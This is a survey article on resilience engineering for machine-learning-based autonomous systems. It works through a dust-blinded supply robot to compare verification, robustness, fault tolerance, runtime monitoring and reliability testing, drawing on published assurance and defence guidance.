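# Resilience engineering for learning-enabled autonomous systems

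## Learning-enabled systems, assurance and the meanings of resilience

Resilience engineering for learning-enabled autonomous systems is the work of keeping robots, vehicles and aircraft that rely on machine learning working acceptably after something goes wrong that testing did not cover. A learning-enabled autonomous system acts without continuous human direction and has at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. In a self-driving car, the software that detects pedestrians in camera images is usually a learned component, unlike the brakes. The field took its name from an older branch of safety research on hospitals, airlines and space missions, and engineers have since given "resilience" a second meaning.

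### A robot with a camera and a wheel counter

A ground robot carrying supplies along a dirt track might steer by a camera and a neural network trained on photographs in which people had marked the track, the grass and the obstacles. The robot can also estimate its position from the rotation of its wheels, a technique called odometry. If the left wheel rolls a distance L and the right wheel a distance R in one small step, and the wheels are a width b apart, the robot has moved forward by about (L + R)/2 and turned through about (R − L)/b radians. The robot adds up thousands of these steps. Nothing outside it corrects the sum, so every slip on loose ground stays in the estimate, and a heading error of one degree puts the robot about 1.7 metres off its line after 100 metres. Odometry also can't detect a person on the track, but it is unaffected by dust on the lens. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques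 for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) gives switching from perception to odometry as an example of a system recognising its own degraded performance and adapting.

Engineers can build such a robot in a modular or an end-to-end way. In a modular design, the image model belongs to a perception subsystem that builds a map, a planner chooses a path across the map, and a controller turns the path into wheel commands. In an end-to-end design, one trained network computes the steering angle directly from the camera image. Ellis and colleagues considered only modular designs, partly because each part's responsibility is clear and partly because industry and government vehicles used them more often at the time. The choice also affects resilience, because a modular robot's planner can take its position from either the camera or the wheels, and the robot can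 switch between them. An end-to-end network doesn't allow such a switch unless its designers add a second controller alongside it.

### How a model can be wrong when nothing has broken

If the engineers test the model on photographs they held back and it labels 98 per cent of the pixels correctly, that figure holds for pictures like the ones they collected. Ellis and colleagues warn that accuracy on a test set can give too much confidence, because it rests on the assumption that most future data will resemble past data. Engineers call a difference between conditions in training and conditions in use distribution shift, and an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution. A film of dust lowers the contrast of every frame and may leave a brown smear along the bottom, which the model may well label as track. An ordinary image model of this kind gives every pixel one of the labels it learned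 and has no label for pixels it cannot recognise.

No part has broken in this situation. The camera records the light that reaches it. The network has the same weights it had when it passed the test, and if it has stopped learning it is deterministic, so the same picture will produce the same labels every time. Ellis and colleagues suggest treating a wrong prediction as the equivalent of a software fault. This is useful for counting errors, but it obscures the fact that a programmer can correct a faulty line of code, whereas the cause of a wrong label is spread across the training data and a very large number of weights.

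Dust is only one possible cause. An attacker can also place a printed patch in view of the camera, or the model may have learned something other than what its makers believe. In an example from Ellis and colleagues, a programmer thinks an agent has learned to travel to a goal square, but it has actually learned to travel to a green square, and nobody will notice the difference until the goal is another colour.

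More testing helps less than one would hope, because dust, mud, glare and weather vary far more than any collection of photographs shows, and nobody has a list of the variations. The number of possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels is 16,777,216 raised to the power 65,536, which has more than 470,000 digits, but this count overstates the difficulty because nearly all of those images are speckle that no camera will record.

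### Assurance, verification, validation and the V-model

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Verification supplies part of that evidence by checking that the system meets its stated requirements, for example that the robot stops at least two metres short of any obstacle taller than 30 centimetres. Validation checks that the system does what its users need, and it can fail even when the system meets every requirement. If the requirements cover only clean air and daylight, and the track turns out to be dusty, the robot can pass verification and still be useless to its users.

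The V-model draws the engineering lifecycle as a V. The left arm descends from the users' needs through the system requirements and the architecture to the detailed design of each part. Construction is at the bottom. The right arm rises through the tests. Component tests check the component design, integration tests check the architecture, system tests check the requirements, and acceptance trials check the users' needs. Operation and maintenance come next, and Ellis and colleagues place resilience engineering there. The V-model depends on a written specification of what each test should check. Such a specification is hard to write for a learned component. Engineers train a model to recognise a dirt track, for example, because they cannot write a complete description of one.

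### What each term means when dust covers the lens

Reliability is the probability that a system is working at a given time, which engineers estimate from operating records. If dust ends one in fifty of a robot's trips, sealing the camera housing might reduce that to one in five hundred, making the robot more reliable. But the failure rate doesn't show what the robot does when a trip goes wrong. IEEE's *System Resiliency* distinguishes reliable systems, which avoid failure, from resilient ones, whose designers accept that failures will happen and plan for degradation and recovery.

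A robust robot keeps steering by camera through the dust. Its engineers may have added artificially dusty pictures to the training set, so that a thin film no longer makes it mislabel what it sees. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on teams of robots, defines robustness as withstanding adverse conditions without structural change, and ties it to disturbances of bounded size. The robot does nothing differently in the dust, and a thick enough layer will still make it fail.

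Fault tolerance is narrower. A draft international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), describes it as a technique to continue functioning "with certain faults present". Engineers list the faults they expect and provide for each. A second camera lets the robot tolerate the failure of the first, but if the two sit side by side, the same cloud of dust will cover both. (Strictly, dust is not a fault in the draft's vocabulary, which keeps that word for defects in the system itself.) Jackson (2016), in *Principles for Resilient Design*, separates physical redundancy, or two identical ways of doing a critical task, from functional redundancy, or two physically different ways. Brtis, Cureton and colleagues point out in *System Resilience*, an article in a reference work for systems engineers, that functional redundancy gives some protection against a single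 cause that disables every copy. The camera and the wheel counter are functionally redundant for measuring position but not for seeing obstacles.

A resilient robot changes its behaviour when it detects that its camera image is no longer good enough for safe steering. It slows down, estimates its position from its wheels and creeps to a place where it can stop safely, then resumes normal driving once someone has wiped the lens. It delivers less in the meantime. The draft standard allows for this because it defines resilience as the "ability to provide required capability when faced with adversity", and what users require under adversity can differ from what they require on an ordinary day. Jackson calls this satisficing and gives the example of US Airways Flight 1549, which hit a flock of geese and came down on the Hudson River, where the aircraft was lost but everyone on board survived.

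Causes that nobody listed are harder to handle. If a spider's web or spray from a lorry had blocked the lens, a response triggered by dust would never have started, but one triggered by the loss of usable vision would have. The draft standard recommends the second approach, which starts from the required capability and how to restore it, "whatever the source of failure".

These boundaries are less settled than the dusty lens example suggests. The draft standard and *resilient systems*, the charter of a working group at the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), list robustness among the means to resilience, while Prorok and colleagues contrast the two. Engineers also disagree about whether a preprogrammed switch to odometry is more than fault tolerance. From here on, robustness means withstanding disturbances of an anticipated kind and size without reorganising. Resilience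 means keeping or regaining acceptable function after a disruption, including an unanticipated one, by changing behaviour or organisation.

### Two traditions behind the word

According to the *Preface* to *Safety-II in Practice*, the first noted use of the term "resilience engineering" was in a presentation that the safety researcher David Woods made for NASA in 2000, after a series of accidents in space exploration. Experts first met in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004, and in 2006 Woods, Erik Hollnagel and Nancy Leveson edited the book that launched the field. It dealt mostly with organisations. In *Resilience Engineering*, a review of the first twenty years, Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) trace the field partly to dissatisfaction with linear cause-and-effect models of accidents, and partly to studies of how people and machines work together in dangerous jobs.

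Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, defines resilience as the opposite of brittleness, which is a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past its limits. He calls this form of resilience graceful extensibility, in which a system extends past its old limits by drawing on new resources, responses, relationships and priorities, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty event. The quantity to watch is the remaining capacity to respond, because a system near saturation is using most of its capacity on current problems and has little left for new ones. The evidence comes from case studies of hospitals, armies, software operations and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. These studies describe in detail how people improvise, but they do not yield a number that an engineer could put in a specification for a robot. Woods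 hopes to derive one through control engineering.

Hollnagel has moved further from treating resilience as a property. The 2006 book defined it as an organisation's ability to maintain or regain "a dynamically stable state" after a major mishap or under continuous stress. By 2010 the definition had become the ability to adjust before, during or after changes and disturbances to sustain required operations. In *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel now prefers to speak of resilient performance, which is something a system does and which includes making use of opportunities. He divides it into the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. Herrera and colleagues note that, by his own account, he based this scheme on pragmatic reasoning, not empirical data.

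Systems engineers took up the idea within a few years. In *Towards a Conceptual Framework for Resilience Engineering*, Madni and Jackson (2009) offered principles for building systems that avoid accidents through anticipation, survive disruptions through recovery and grow through adaptation. They treated resilience as something to design, though they still began from the finding that organisational factors, more often than human error, create the conditions for failure. In December 2009, an INCOSE seminar notice, *Architecting Resilient Systems* (2009), credited the safety scientists with pioneering the work and stated that there was general agreement on what resilience was.

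In *Four concepts for resilience*, Woods (2015) found that people used the word to mean rebound after trauma, robustness, graceful extensibility, or the capacity to keep adapting over long periods. He thought that confusing resilience with robustness was misleading, and that resilience engineering should focus on graceful extensibility and long-run adaptation. Brtis and colleagues concede that engineers' use of the term brought "a proliferation of alternative definitions".

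The engineers produced working tools. Jackson lists 14 primary principles and 20 supporting ones, and says that most are heuristics, which experts can expect to work most of the time. Brtis and colleagues divide resilience into avoiding, withstanding and recovering from adversity. They also give a template for a resilience requirement that names the system, the adversity, the capability at stake, the time frame and the target. A requirement for the robot might be that when dust blocks half of the lens during a delivery, the robot shall within ten seconds either be moving safely at reduced speed or be standing clear of the track. A test team can check whether the robot meets this requirement, and can measure how much performance it lost and for how long. The draft standard reached its first edition in June 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026).

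### The cost of leaving people out

From here on, resilience is meant in the systems-engineering sense, as a property of the machine that engineers design in and measure. This sense fits because somebody has to specify, buy and test the robot, but it leaves out the people around the machine. Woods argues that systems are generally more brittle than those responsible for them realise, because staff see trouble coming and fill the gaps. A robot might run for a year without a dust incident because it copes well, or because a technician wipes the lens every morning and keeps the robot indoors on windy days. The operating record would look the same either way, so a buyer could not tell from it whether the robot would cope at a site with no technician.

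Relying on people also carries a risk. Herrera and colleagues report safety researcher Sidney Dekker's warning that enthusiasm for flexible, adaptable staff can lead to those staff being held accountable for safety.

INCOSE counts humans among the parts of an engineered system, and the draft standard notes that resilience often depends on the people who maintain and repair the machine. Autonomy removes the operator, and so removes what Brtis and colleagues call a "unique capability for agile and adaptable thinking and action". After the bird strike, Flight 1549 had other sources of power and control, and a pilot to decide how to use them. The robot still has its wheel counter when dust obscures the camera, but the decision to trust the counter instead of the camera has to come from software written beforehand or from a remote person who may not answer in time.

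## Where resilience engineering sits in the systems-engineering lifecycle

Ellis and colleagues presented their mapping in 2022 at an IEEE conference on assured autonomy. They made it to help acquisition professionals, who buy complex systems for an organisation, plan tests and explain risks to their leaders. The mapping places recent assurance techniques at the stages they support in the V-model of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Ellis and colleagues used the V-model only for sorting and did not recommend it over other ways of running a project. The stages fall into three phases: development, acquisition and sustainment. Resilience engineering comes last, in one paragraph under sustainment.

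### Development, acquisition and sustainment

Development covers design, construction and integration. The first group of techniques comes from AI safety research, which tries to make a trained system do what its designer intended without harming anyone. One problem it studies is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designer did not want. Ellis and colleagues caution that this work mostly concerns agents in artificial environments, not physical robots. A second group uses human feedback. People can demonstrate the behaviour they want by driving the robot, take over when it errs, or rank its attempts afterwards, all of which may be easier than describing that behaviour in writing.

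Uncertainty estimation attaches a measure of doubt to each prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation that more data cannot remove, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, so a robot trained on few dusty images should show high epistemic uncertainty in dusty conditions. Cost-sensitive learning penalises some errors more than others, because a needless stop does less harm than hitting a pedestrian. Formal methods prove properties of a mathematical model of the system without running it, or generate a controller directly from a specification. Many of these guarantees hold only in an unchanging environment, and the calculations become very large as the number of possible states grows.

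Ellis and colleagues use "acquisition" to mean the test and evaluation of something already built. Under this heading they list safety standards, software testing, automated test generation and metrics. They favour test generators that search for scenarios near the boundary between success and failure. Among the metrics, they warn about neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that a set of tests activates. Researchers proposed it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program that its tests run, but later work found neuron coverage insufficient as a measure of testing.

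Sustainment covers handover to users, operation and maintenance, and contains only runtime monitoring and resilience engineering. Ellis and colleagues concluded from the number of references in each part of the paper that most research had gone into development.

### Whole systems and single components

The mapping's second axis is the scope of the test, which may be the whole system, a learned component or a traditional component such as a motor. The right measurement depends on the scope. Ellis and colleagues suggest judging a whole system by the outcome of a mission, and a learned component by its uncertainty, its robustness to changed surroundings and its ability to "fail gracefully and recover from faults".

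Graceful failure and recovery do not fit well at component level. The supply robot's image model cannot recover from dust by itself. At most it can signal low confidence, and the planner, the wheel counter and the software that chooses between them have to handle the recovery. A test of recovery has to include all of these components.

Ellis and colleagues also separate white-box techniques, which need the source code or a model of the system, from black-box techniques, which use only inputs and outputs. They consider white-box techniques better for components and black-box techniques often better for whole systems. Covering the robot's lens and timing how long it takes to stop is a black-box test. It is a good test of resilience, but the robot may pass only because its image model happened to label the smear as a rock. To find out why it stopped, testers need a record of what the software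 computed. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends building in such recording, which it calls cognitive instrumentation, so that testers can trace bad behaviour to perception, reasoning or decision-making.

### What the paragraph on resilience claims

Ellis and colleagues say that resilience techniques aim to build systems that keep working despite faults and disturbances, and that these techniques quantify the effect of degraded performance and the system's robustness to faults, and predict things such as the expected time until recovery. They also say that "resilience monitoring" lets a system recognise degraded performance and adapt, as when the robot switches from its camera to odometry. Sensor limitations, dust or debris, and adversarial attacks are among the causes they name for the inaccuracies that a system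 might have to accommodate. They report no experiment in the paragraph, and they don't explain how the robot would recognise the degradation or when it should rely on the camera again.

Runtime monitoring, the other sustainment technique, is narrower. A monitor checks the running system against specifications that engineers wrote beforehand and reports whether the system satisfies or violates them, but does not determine what the system should do next. One example in the mapping is an adaptive cruise control that researchers monitored in a driving simulator. If the specification requires the supply robot to stay two metres from every obstacle on its map, and dust has kept an obstacle off the map, the monitor will report no violation before the robot hits it.

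The Department of Defense guidebook describes runtime assurance, in which a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software can intervene and bring the machine to a fail-safe condition. *Resilience Modeling*, by Cureton, Brtis and colleagues, goes further and describes resilience contracts, which Madni, Erwin and Sievers proposed in 2020. An ordinary design contract states what a component guarantees as long as its assumptions hold. A resilience contract adds a model in which the true state of the system is partly hidden (a partially observable Markov decision process), so the software has to work with probabilities. The software assesses the situation, chooses an action and carries it out, then reassesses and decides whether to keep the plan.

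For the robot, the hidden state might be whether the lens is blocked. Suppose that this is true 2 per cent of the time, and that the camera and the wheels disagree about position in 90 per cent of checks when the lens is blocked and 5 per cent when it is clear. After one disagreement, the probability of a blocked lens is

0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27.

A second disagreement, if independent of the first, raises it to about 0.87. The robot might slow down at the first figure and stop using the camera at the second. A monitor with a fixed rule could raise an alarm at either point, but the contract also covers choosing the action and checking whether it worked. The contract's weakness is that somebody has to supply the list of states and the probabilities, which is hardest for disruptions that nobody has seen. Including a broad state such as "vision unusable" helps the list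 cover such disruptions, but the probabilities are still hard to supply.

### Why sustainment is too late to start

There is a reasonable case for placing resilience engineering in operation if the mapping shows only where a technique takes effect. The robot encounters the dust during operation, which is also when it switches to its wheels and when a technician wipes the lens.

But a buyer who plans from the mapping could easily conclude that resilience can wait until delivery. By then most of the choices have been made, and the work they involve is not maintenance. The robot's planner must already be able to accept a position from either source. Since odometry cannot detect a person, the robot also needs a second obstacle sensor, perhaps an ultrasonic one, with a mounting, a power supply and software to read it. On a track four metres wide, a robot one metre wide has 1.5 metres to spare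 on each side, and a steady heading error of one degree uses that up after about 86 metres. The site therefore needs stopping places closer together than that, and closer still if the wheels slip.

The mapping is more flexible about other techniques. Ellis and colleagues put formal methods under development but note that one branch, model checking, may suit acquisition better, and they allow that standards may apply in all three phases. They also suggest that a project's early milestones might demonstrate "anti-fragility", usually understood as the capacity to improve under stress, with proof that the system can accomplish its mission coming later. Demonstrating anti-fragility that early would be hard to reconcile with starting resilience work only after delivery.

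The Department of Defense guidebook describes a team that applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis before a flight test of an uncrewed aircraft under neural-network control. This method examines how giving, omitting or mistiming each command could lead to harm. Although the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes were already complete, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. Some of the issues concerned the fallback. The handover between software and human was sometimes ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make that transition safe might not have been safe. This is one case, and the Department warns that results vary with the analysts' skill. Still, it is good evidence that the usual reviews can miss a faulty fallback and that analysts can find the fault before the aircraft flies.

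### Resilience tasks at each stage

The table below revises the mapping to include resilience tasks along the whole V. The tasks draw on the work of Brtis and colleagues, ISO/IEC's 2024 draft standard and the Department of Defense guidebook. The right-hand column applies them to the supply robot.

| Stage | Resilience task | Example for the supply robot |
|---|---|---|
| Users' needs | Identify what could degrade the service, and agree what users will accept when it happens | Users accept a late delivery but not a robot stranded across the track |
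| Requirements | Set measurable targets for performance under adversity, with time limits | Within ten seconds of losing half the lens, the robot is moving safely at reduced speed or standing clear |
| Architecture | Provide a physically different way to do each critical task, and a safe state | The planner accepts a position from camera or wheels, and an ultrasonic sensor looks for obstacles |
| Design and training | Set the switching thresholds, and isolate safety-critical code | Engineers choose the level of doubt at which the robot slows, and keep the stopping software separate from the image model |
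| Integration | Introduce faults where parts meet | Testers cover the lens on the move and check that the position estimate does not jump at the switch |
| Test and evaluation | Follow each failure through to recovery, and measure the loss | Testers record the speed lost, the time to a safe stop and whether normal driving resumes |
| Operation and maintenance | Monitor, recover, keep records, and test again after changes | Technicians review every switch to odometry and repeat the lens test after retraining the image model |

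If nobody writes the ten-second requirement, the testers will have nothing to check later. Under the draft standard, the buyer also puts acceptance criteria for performance under adversity into the supplier's contract, a task the V leaves out. Ellis and colleagues wrote for buyers, so this is probably the most costly omission in their placement. If the contract covers only clean air, the supplier may reasonably charge extra for the second sensor.

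The last row matters more for a learned component than for a motor. Retraining can change how often the image model's output is uncertain and for which images, so a threshold that worked before retraining may be wrong afterward, even if nobody has changed the fallback.

### Where engineering and defence guidance put resilience

In the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, Brtis and colleagues say that resilience belongs in the whole life cycle, "but most especially in early life cycle activities" that lead to requirements. They add that those requirements must be mature before engineers use them to choose an architecture. ISO/IEC's draft has a table of tasks that runs from purchasing and mission analysis to validation, with no row for operation or maintenance, which is almost the reverse of the 2022 mapping. The omission looks more like a gap in the table than a matter of principle, because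 the draft's scope and the introduction to the published edition both include operations among the processes where engineers apply resilience techniques.

The early placement also bears on whether resilience engineering should be a separate assurance discipline. Once resilience requirements exist, Brtis and colleagues would manage them along with all the others. They group resilience with safety, security and reliability, which often deal with the same losses and design techniques, and they want specialists in these fields to share information and decisions. This counts against a separate process but is compatible with separate expertise. Under the draft standard, organisations are to identify and develop people skilled in resilience engineering.

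The 2025 US defence guidebook discusses resilience in several places but has no chapter on it, and its glossary defines runtime monitoring but not resilience. Resilience appears mainly as the intended outcome of failure path testing, in which testers feed in invalid data, cut the network or exhaust the memory, then check that the system retries, falls back or loses functions gradually. The Department acknowledges that it is difficult to map every failure path in a complex system. Related advice appears under code isolation during development and under post-acceptance testing, where testers put the fielded system through unusual and difficult scenarios.

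The rules for operational testing, which examines a system in realistic use, come closer to addressing the robot's problem, although they don't use resilience as a heading. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual on the subject, sets the criteria as effectiveness, suitability, survivability and, where relevant, lethality. Test organisations must use simulation to explore failure and degraded states safely, enable timely detection of drift in the data, and support reverting to "prior versions or safer modes" when performance becomes a problem. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for it mature, so some robots that most need a fallback will be outside its scope.

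Resilience has a more definite place in the Pentagon's cybersecurity work. There, the Department of Defense defines operational resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, and recover from or adapt to an adverse occurrence, a definition that would apply equally to a dusty lens and a hacked radio. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, describes developmental cyber testing as quantifying and characterising a system's cyber resilience. The department adopted the name Department of War in 2025. Its later web page, *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, states that all the department's systems must undergo such testing, and a dedicated manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), took effect in February 2026. Programme managers therefore have an explicit duty to test resilience to cyberattacks, but they have to piece together the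 equivalent duty for physical hazards such as dust from several documents.

Ellis and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was "little technical research" on bringing resilience techniques into learning-enabled systems, citing a 2020 review of autonomous transport. There still seems to be no common method. In the May 2025 version of their article, Cureton and colleagues called resilience modelling an emerging topic and reported that engineers had no single accepted methodology, even for simple systems. They were writing about engineered systems in general, so their article does not show how much experimental work on learned components has appeared since 2022. Standards bodies and defence officials have meanwhile issued guidance, but a project team that follows it still has to choose its own way of modelling resilience.

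## How resilience engineering differs from verification and fault tolerance

A team that has to choose its own way of modelling resilience might reasonably ask why it needs one. It will verify the robot before release anyway, and engineers built fault-tolerant computers long before anyone spoke of resilience engineering. Some experts in verification and fault tolerance think those fields already cover the subject.

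### Different questions about the same robot

Engineers who verify the supply robot check whether it meets its stated requirements, such as the two-metre stopping distance, assuming that the lens is clean and the wheels grip. Engineers who work on its resilience ask what it will do when one of those assumptions is false, and a good answer to either question is little help with the other.

Most verification ends at release and resumes when somebody changes the software. Resilience work also has to begin before release, but the robot completes it on the track, when it notices that it has lost vision and slows down. A verification team can test the image model in isolation, but a test of recovery has to include the whole robot and perhaps a technician.

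Verification and resilience engineering also produce different evidence. Verification gives a proof, a pass or fail against a requirement, or an estimated failure rate. Reliability engineers write R(t) = Pr(t_f > t), the probability that the time of failure t_f comes later than t, which doesn't describe what happens after t_f. A recovery test records performance over time, including how far it fell and when it came back. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on critical infrastructure such as water and power networks, points out that "reliability must fail" before anyone can see a system recover. In normal use, a very reliable robot therefore yields almost no evidence about its recovery, so testers have to cause disruptions themselves. The paper concedes that resilience is still poorly defined and hard to measure, whereas reliability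 has well-established measures.

The difference matters more when nobody is on board. In *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, a paper about uncrewed ships, Gorman and Payne (2019) observe that engineers normally make a system reliable within a range of operating conditions and rely on the user to keep it inside that range. An autonomous ship on a long voyage may have no such user, so it must be able to protect itself in conditions far outside that range.

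This distinction is less firm than it looks, because once someone has written a recovery target, such as the robot's ten-second requirement, checking it is ordinary verification. The remaining work of resilience engineering is to find out which assumptions could fail and to design a response that works even if nobody knows why they failed.

### How much testing would be enough

Developers cannot avoid the need for resilience by testing every input for surprises, because even a camera with 256 by 256 pixels has 16,777,216^65,536 possible images. A billion test images would cover about one in 10^473,470 of them.

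Testing a random sample of images can support a claim about all possible images, just as a poll can for voters. The sample size needed depends on how rare the failures are, not on how many images are possible.

Suppose a buyer wants to be 95 per cent confident that the robot fails less than once in a million hours. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). The testers need a T so long that a robot with a failure rate of exactly one in a million hours would get through it without failing only 5 per cent of the time:

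exp(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3.0/10⁻⁶ = 3.0 million hours.

One robot running day and night would take about 342 years to log the required hours, and a hundred robots would take about three and a half years, provided that none failed. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. If engineers retrain the image model halfway through, the earlier hours apply to a different robot, so strictly the count starts again.

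A thousand robots can complete the test in about four months, so it is sometimes practical to run enough hours. It is harder to make sure that the test conditions match those of later use. A robot might never fail in clean air but fail once in every thousand hours of dust. It could complete three million hours at a dust-free test site without failing, and further testing there would never reveal the problem. At a site that is dusty 2 per cent of the time, it would fail about once in 50,000 hours, which is twenty times the rate that the test seemed to rule out.

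### Weighting errors by the conditions of use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built the conditions of use into the calculation. Theirs is among the strongest methods available before deployment. It relies on an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs that the system will meet in use, and it estimates the probability λ that a trained model will misclassify a random input from that distribution. (This λ is a probability per input, not a rate per hour.) The researchers divide the space of inputs into m small cells and compute

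λ = Σ Op_i λ_i, summed over cells i = 1 to m,

where Op_i is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the probability that the model gets an input from that cell wrong.

The supply robot's pictures can be divided into two very large cells, clear and dusty. If 98 per cent of the pictures are clear and the model mislabels 0.1 per cent of those, while 2 per cent are dusty and it mislabels 20 per cent of those, then λ = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.20 ≈ 0.005. Dusty pictures account for four-fifths of the errors. If a dry summer raises their share to 10 per cent, λ rises to about 0.021, even though the model has not changed.

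In practice, cells must be small enough that every input in a cell should have the same label. Dong and colleagues therefore make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels. They estimate the profile from collected data by placing a small hump of probability around each example and adding these together. Then they draw random inputs from each cell, count the model's errors, and combine the results into an estimate of λ with an upper confidence bound. In a demonstration with two-dimensional data and 62,500 cells, the model had a test-set error of 1.8 per cent. The average error across the cells was 0.30 per cent, but weighting the cells by the profile raised it to 0.49 per cent, because the errors clustered where inputs were most common.

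Pictures have too many dimensions to divide up in this way. For a simulated underwater vehicle, the researchers used a second neural network to compress each 256 by 256 picture to eight numbers, and estimated the profile from those. They then tested the model on small variations of a sample of pictures. They also tried the method on a physical wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Training the robot's model on deliberately perturbed pictures, known as adversarial training, made it more robust but cut its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large drop can leave the model less reliable overall.

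Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions, two of which matter most for resilience. The first is that the collected data represent the conditions of use. They admit that this may not hold, because engineers usually balance training data across categories, and they suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge or records from similar products. The second concerns cells that contain no data, where the correct label is unknown and the method uses the model's own most common prediction instead. This works where the model is mostly right, but if the model mistakes a brown smear for track every time, the method will count no errors. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption wherever the model does very badly. Their version for images avoids it by sampling only around images that someone has collected, but that leaves out the kinds of image that nobody has collected.

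They doubt that any equally rigorous method could rely on weaker assumptions. If the profile may change, they propose re-estimating it while the system is running and using a detector for sudden shifts. This is sensible advice, and it means even a very good pre-deployment estimate needs some work during operation to stay valid.

### Preparing, adapting and learning

Prorok and colleagues classify methods by when somebody, or the robot itself, sets the description of the stressor. They write f for the objective, such as deliveries completed, and x for the system's decisions over time, such as speed and steering. The symbol φ stands for the "key variables" that describe the stressor, for example how much dust there is and how it alters the picture. Their three approaches are:

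- pre-operative: max over x_0 … x_T of f(x | φ)
- intra-operative: max over φ and x_i … x_{i+T} of f(x, φ)
- post-operative: argmax over φ of f(φ | x_{i−T} … x_i)

In a pre-operative approach, engineers fix φ beforehand, often at its expected or worst value, and choose the best decisions for it. For example, a robot might always drive slowly enough to cope with a film of dust, even in clean air. Prorok and colleagues regard this as typical, since a system designed to withstand five attackers behaves the same way when there are none. They note that their definition of a pre-operative approach resembles robustness. An intra-operative approach revises φ during operation, so the robot slows down only when its picture deteriorates. A post-operative approach uses records of past trips to find a better φ for the next one.

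Taken literally, the intra-operative formula allows the robot to choose whichever belief about the dust would, if true, make for the best trip. The formula makes sense if f also rewards agreement with the sensor readings, as the objective does in estimation problems.

Prorok and colleagues also divide stressors into stochastic and out-of-distribution. For a stochastic stressor, the system has a model g with parameters θ. The robot might know that sensor noise follows a bell curve, for instance, without knowing the next error. The model does not capture an out-of-distribution stressor, so both g and θ have to change. Prorok and colleagues conclude that pre-operative approaches cannot address out-of-distribution stressors, because any disturbance that the engineers include in their model is stochastic. If they leave the disturbance out, "no resilience has been achieved", and the system has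 to deal with it during or after the event.

The conclusion follows largely by definition, because whether a stressor counts as out-of-distribution depends on the model. A spider's web is out-of-distribution for a robot whose model covers only dust, but stochastic for a robot whose model has a state called "vision unusable" that applies whatever the cause. Widening the model turns an impossible case into a possible one, so the argument doesn't show how much engineers can prepare for.

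It also leaves out protection that doesn't require a model of the stressor. If the robot never exceeds walking pace and has a soft bumper, it will do less harm in a collision, whatever the cause. The engineers chose both features before deployment without thinking of spiders. These features may not count as resilience in the sense used here, since the robot doesn't change its behaviour, but they do reduce the harm from a stressor that nobody modelled.

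Adaptation depends on preparation, since a robot can revise g only to something that its software can represent. The switch to odometry is preprogrammed, perhaps years in advance, but it belongs with the intra-operative approaches because that label describes when the robot responds, and the robot switches only when vision is poor. Prorok and colleagues are right that engineers never finish listing the possible disturbances, so they have to leave some decisions until the robot is in use. Experience with real systems supports this point, and the formulas add no further support.

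### Fault tolerance and the dependability view

Reliability engineers often analyse redundant equipment with a fault tree, which combines elementary failures through AND and OR gates to give the probability of a larger failure. For the supply robot, a tree might join "camera blocked" and "wheel estimate wrong" with an AND. If the probabilities are 2 per cent and 1 per cent and the events are independent, the robot loses track of its position 0.02 per cent of the time.

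The wheel estimate gets worse with distance, so the second probability depends on when the first event happened and how far away the next stopping place is. Gorman and Payne argue that ordinary fault trees do not accurately account for the mechanisms that contain a fault and restore function. A system that responds to feedback needs an analysis of how it behaves over time. They describe one option, a dynamic fault tree, which adds time to the usual logic. They want resilience to extend reliability analysis rather than replace it.

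The French computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie treated resilience as an extension of dependability, which his summer-school lecture *Resilience* (2007) defined as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". His later slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, define resilience as the persistence of dependability when facing changes. The changes can be functional, environmental or technological, can take seconds or years, and can be foreseen, foreseeable or unforeseen. Laprie noted that computing specialists had used "resilient" for more than thirty years, mostly as a substitute for "fault tolerant", and he described resilience as a generalisation of fault tolerance to "change tolerance". He matched the new requirements for resilience to the four established means of dependability: preventing, tolerating, removing and forecasting faults.

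This seriously challenges any claim that resilience engineering is new, because Laprie's list includes unforeseen changes, which advocates of resilience usually treat as specific to their field. His framework also allows for a specification that fails to describe what the system should do, so the complaint that verification takes the requirements for granted doesn't apply to it. The framework handles partial service less well. Laprie defines a failure as a departure from correct service, so a robot that returns slowly and arrives late has either had a minor failure or delivered correct service, depending on the specification, whereas an engineer working on resilience would want to know how late it was.

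Laprie wrote that because systems change continuously, engineers need to complement verification before deployment with verification in operation, and few resilience engineers would object to that. He outlined a project that would copy a running system from snapshots, then test the copies and inject disturbances into them without altering the original. For the supply robot, this might mean running a copy of its software each night on artificially dusty versions of that day's pictures.

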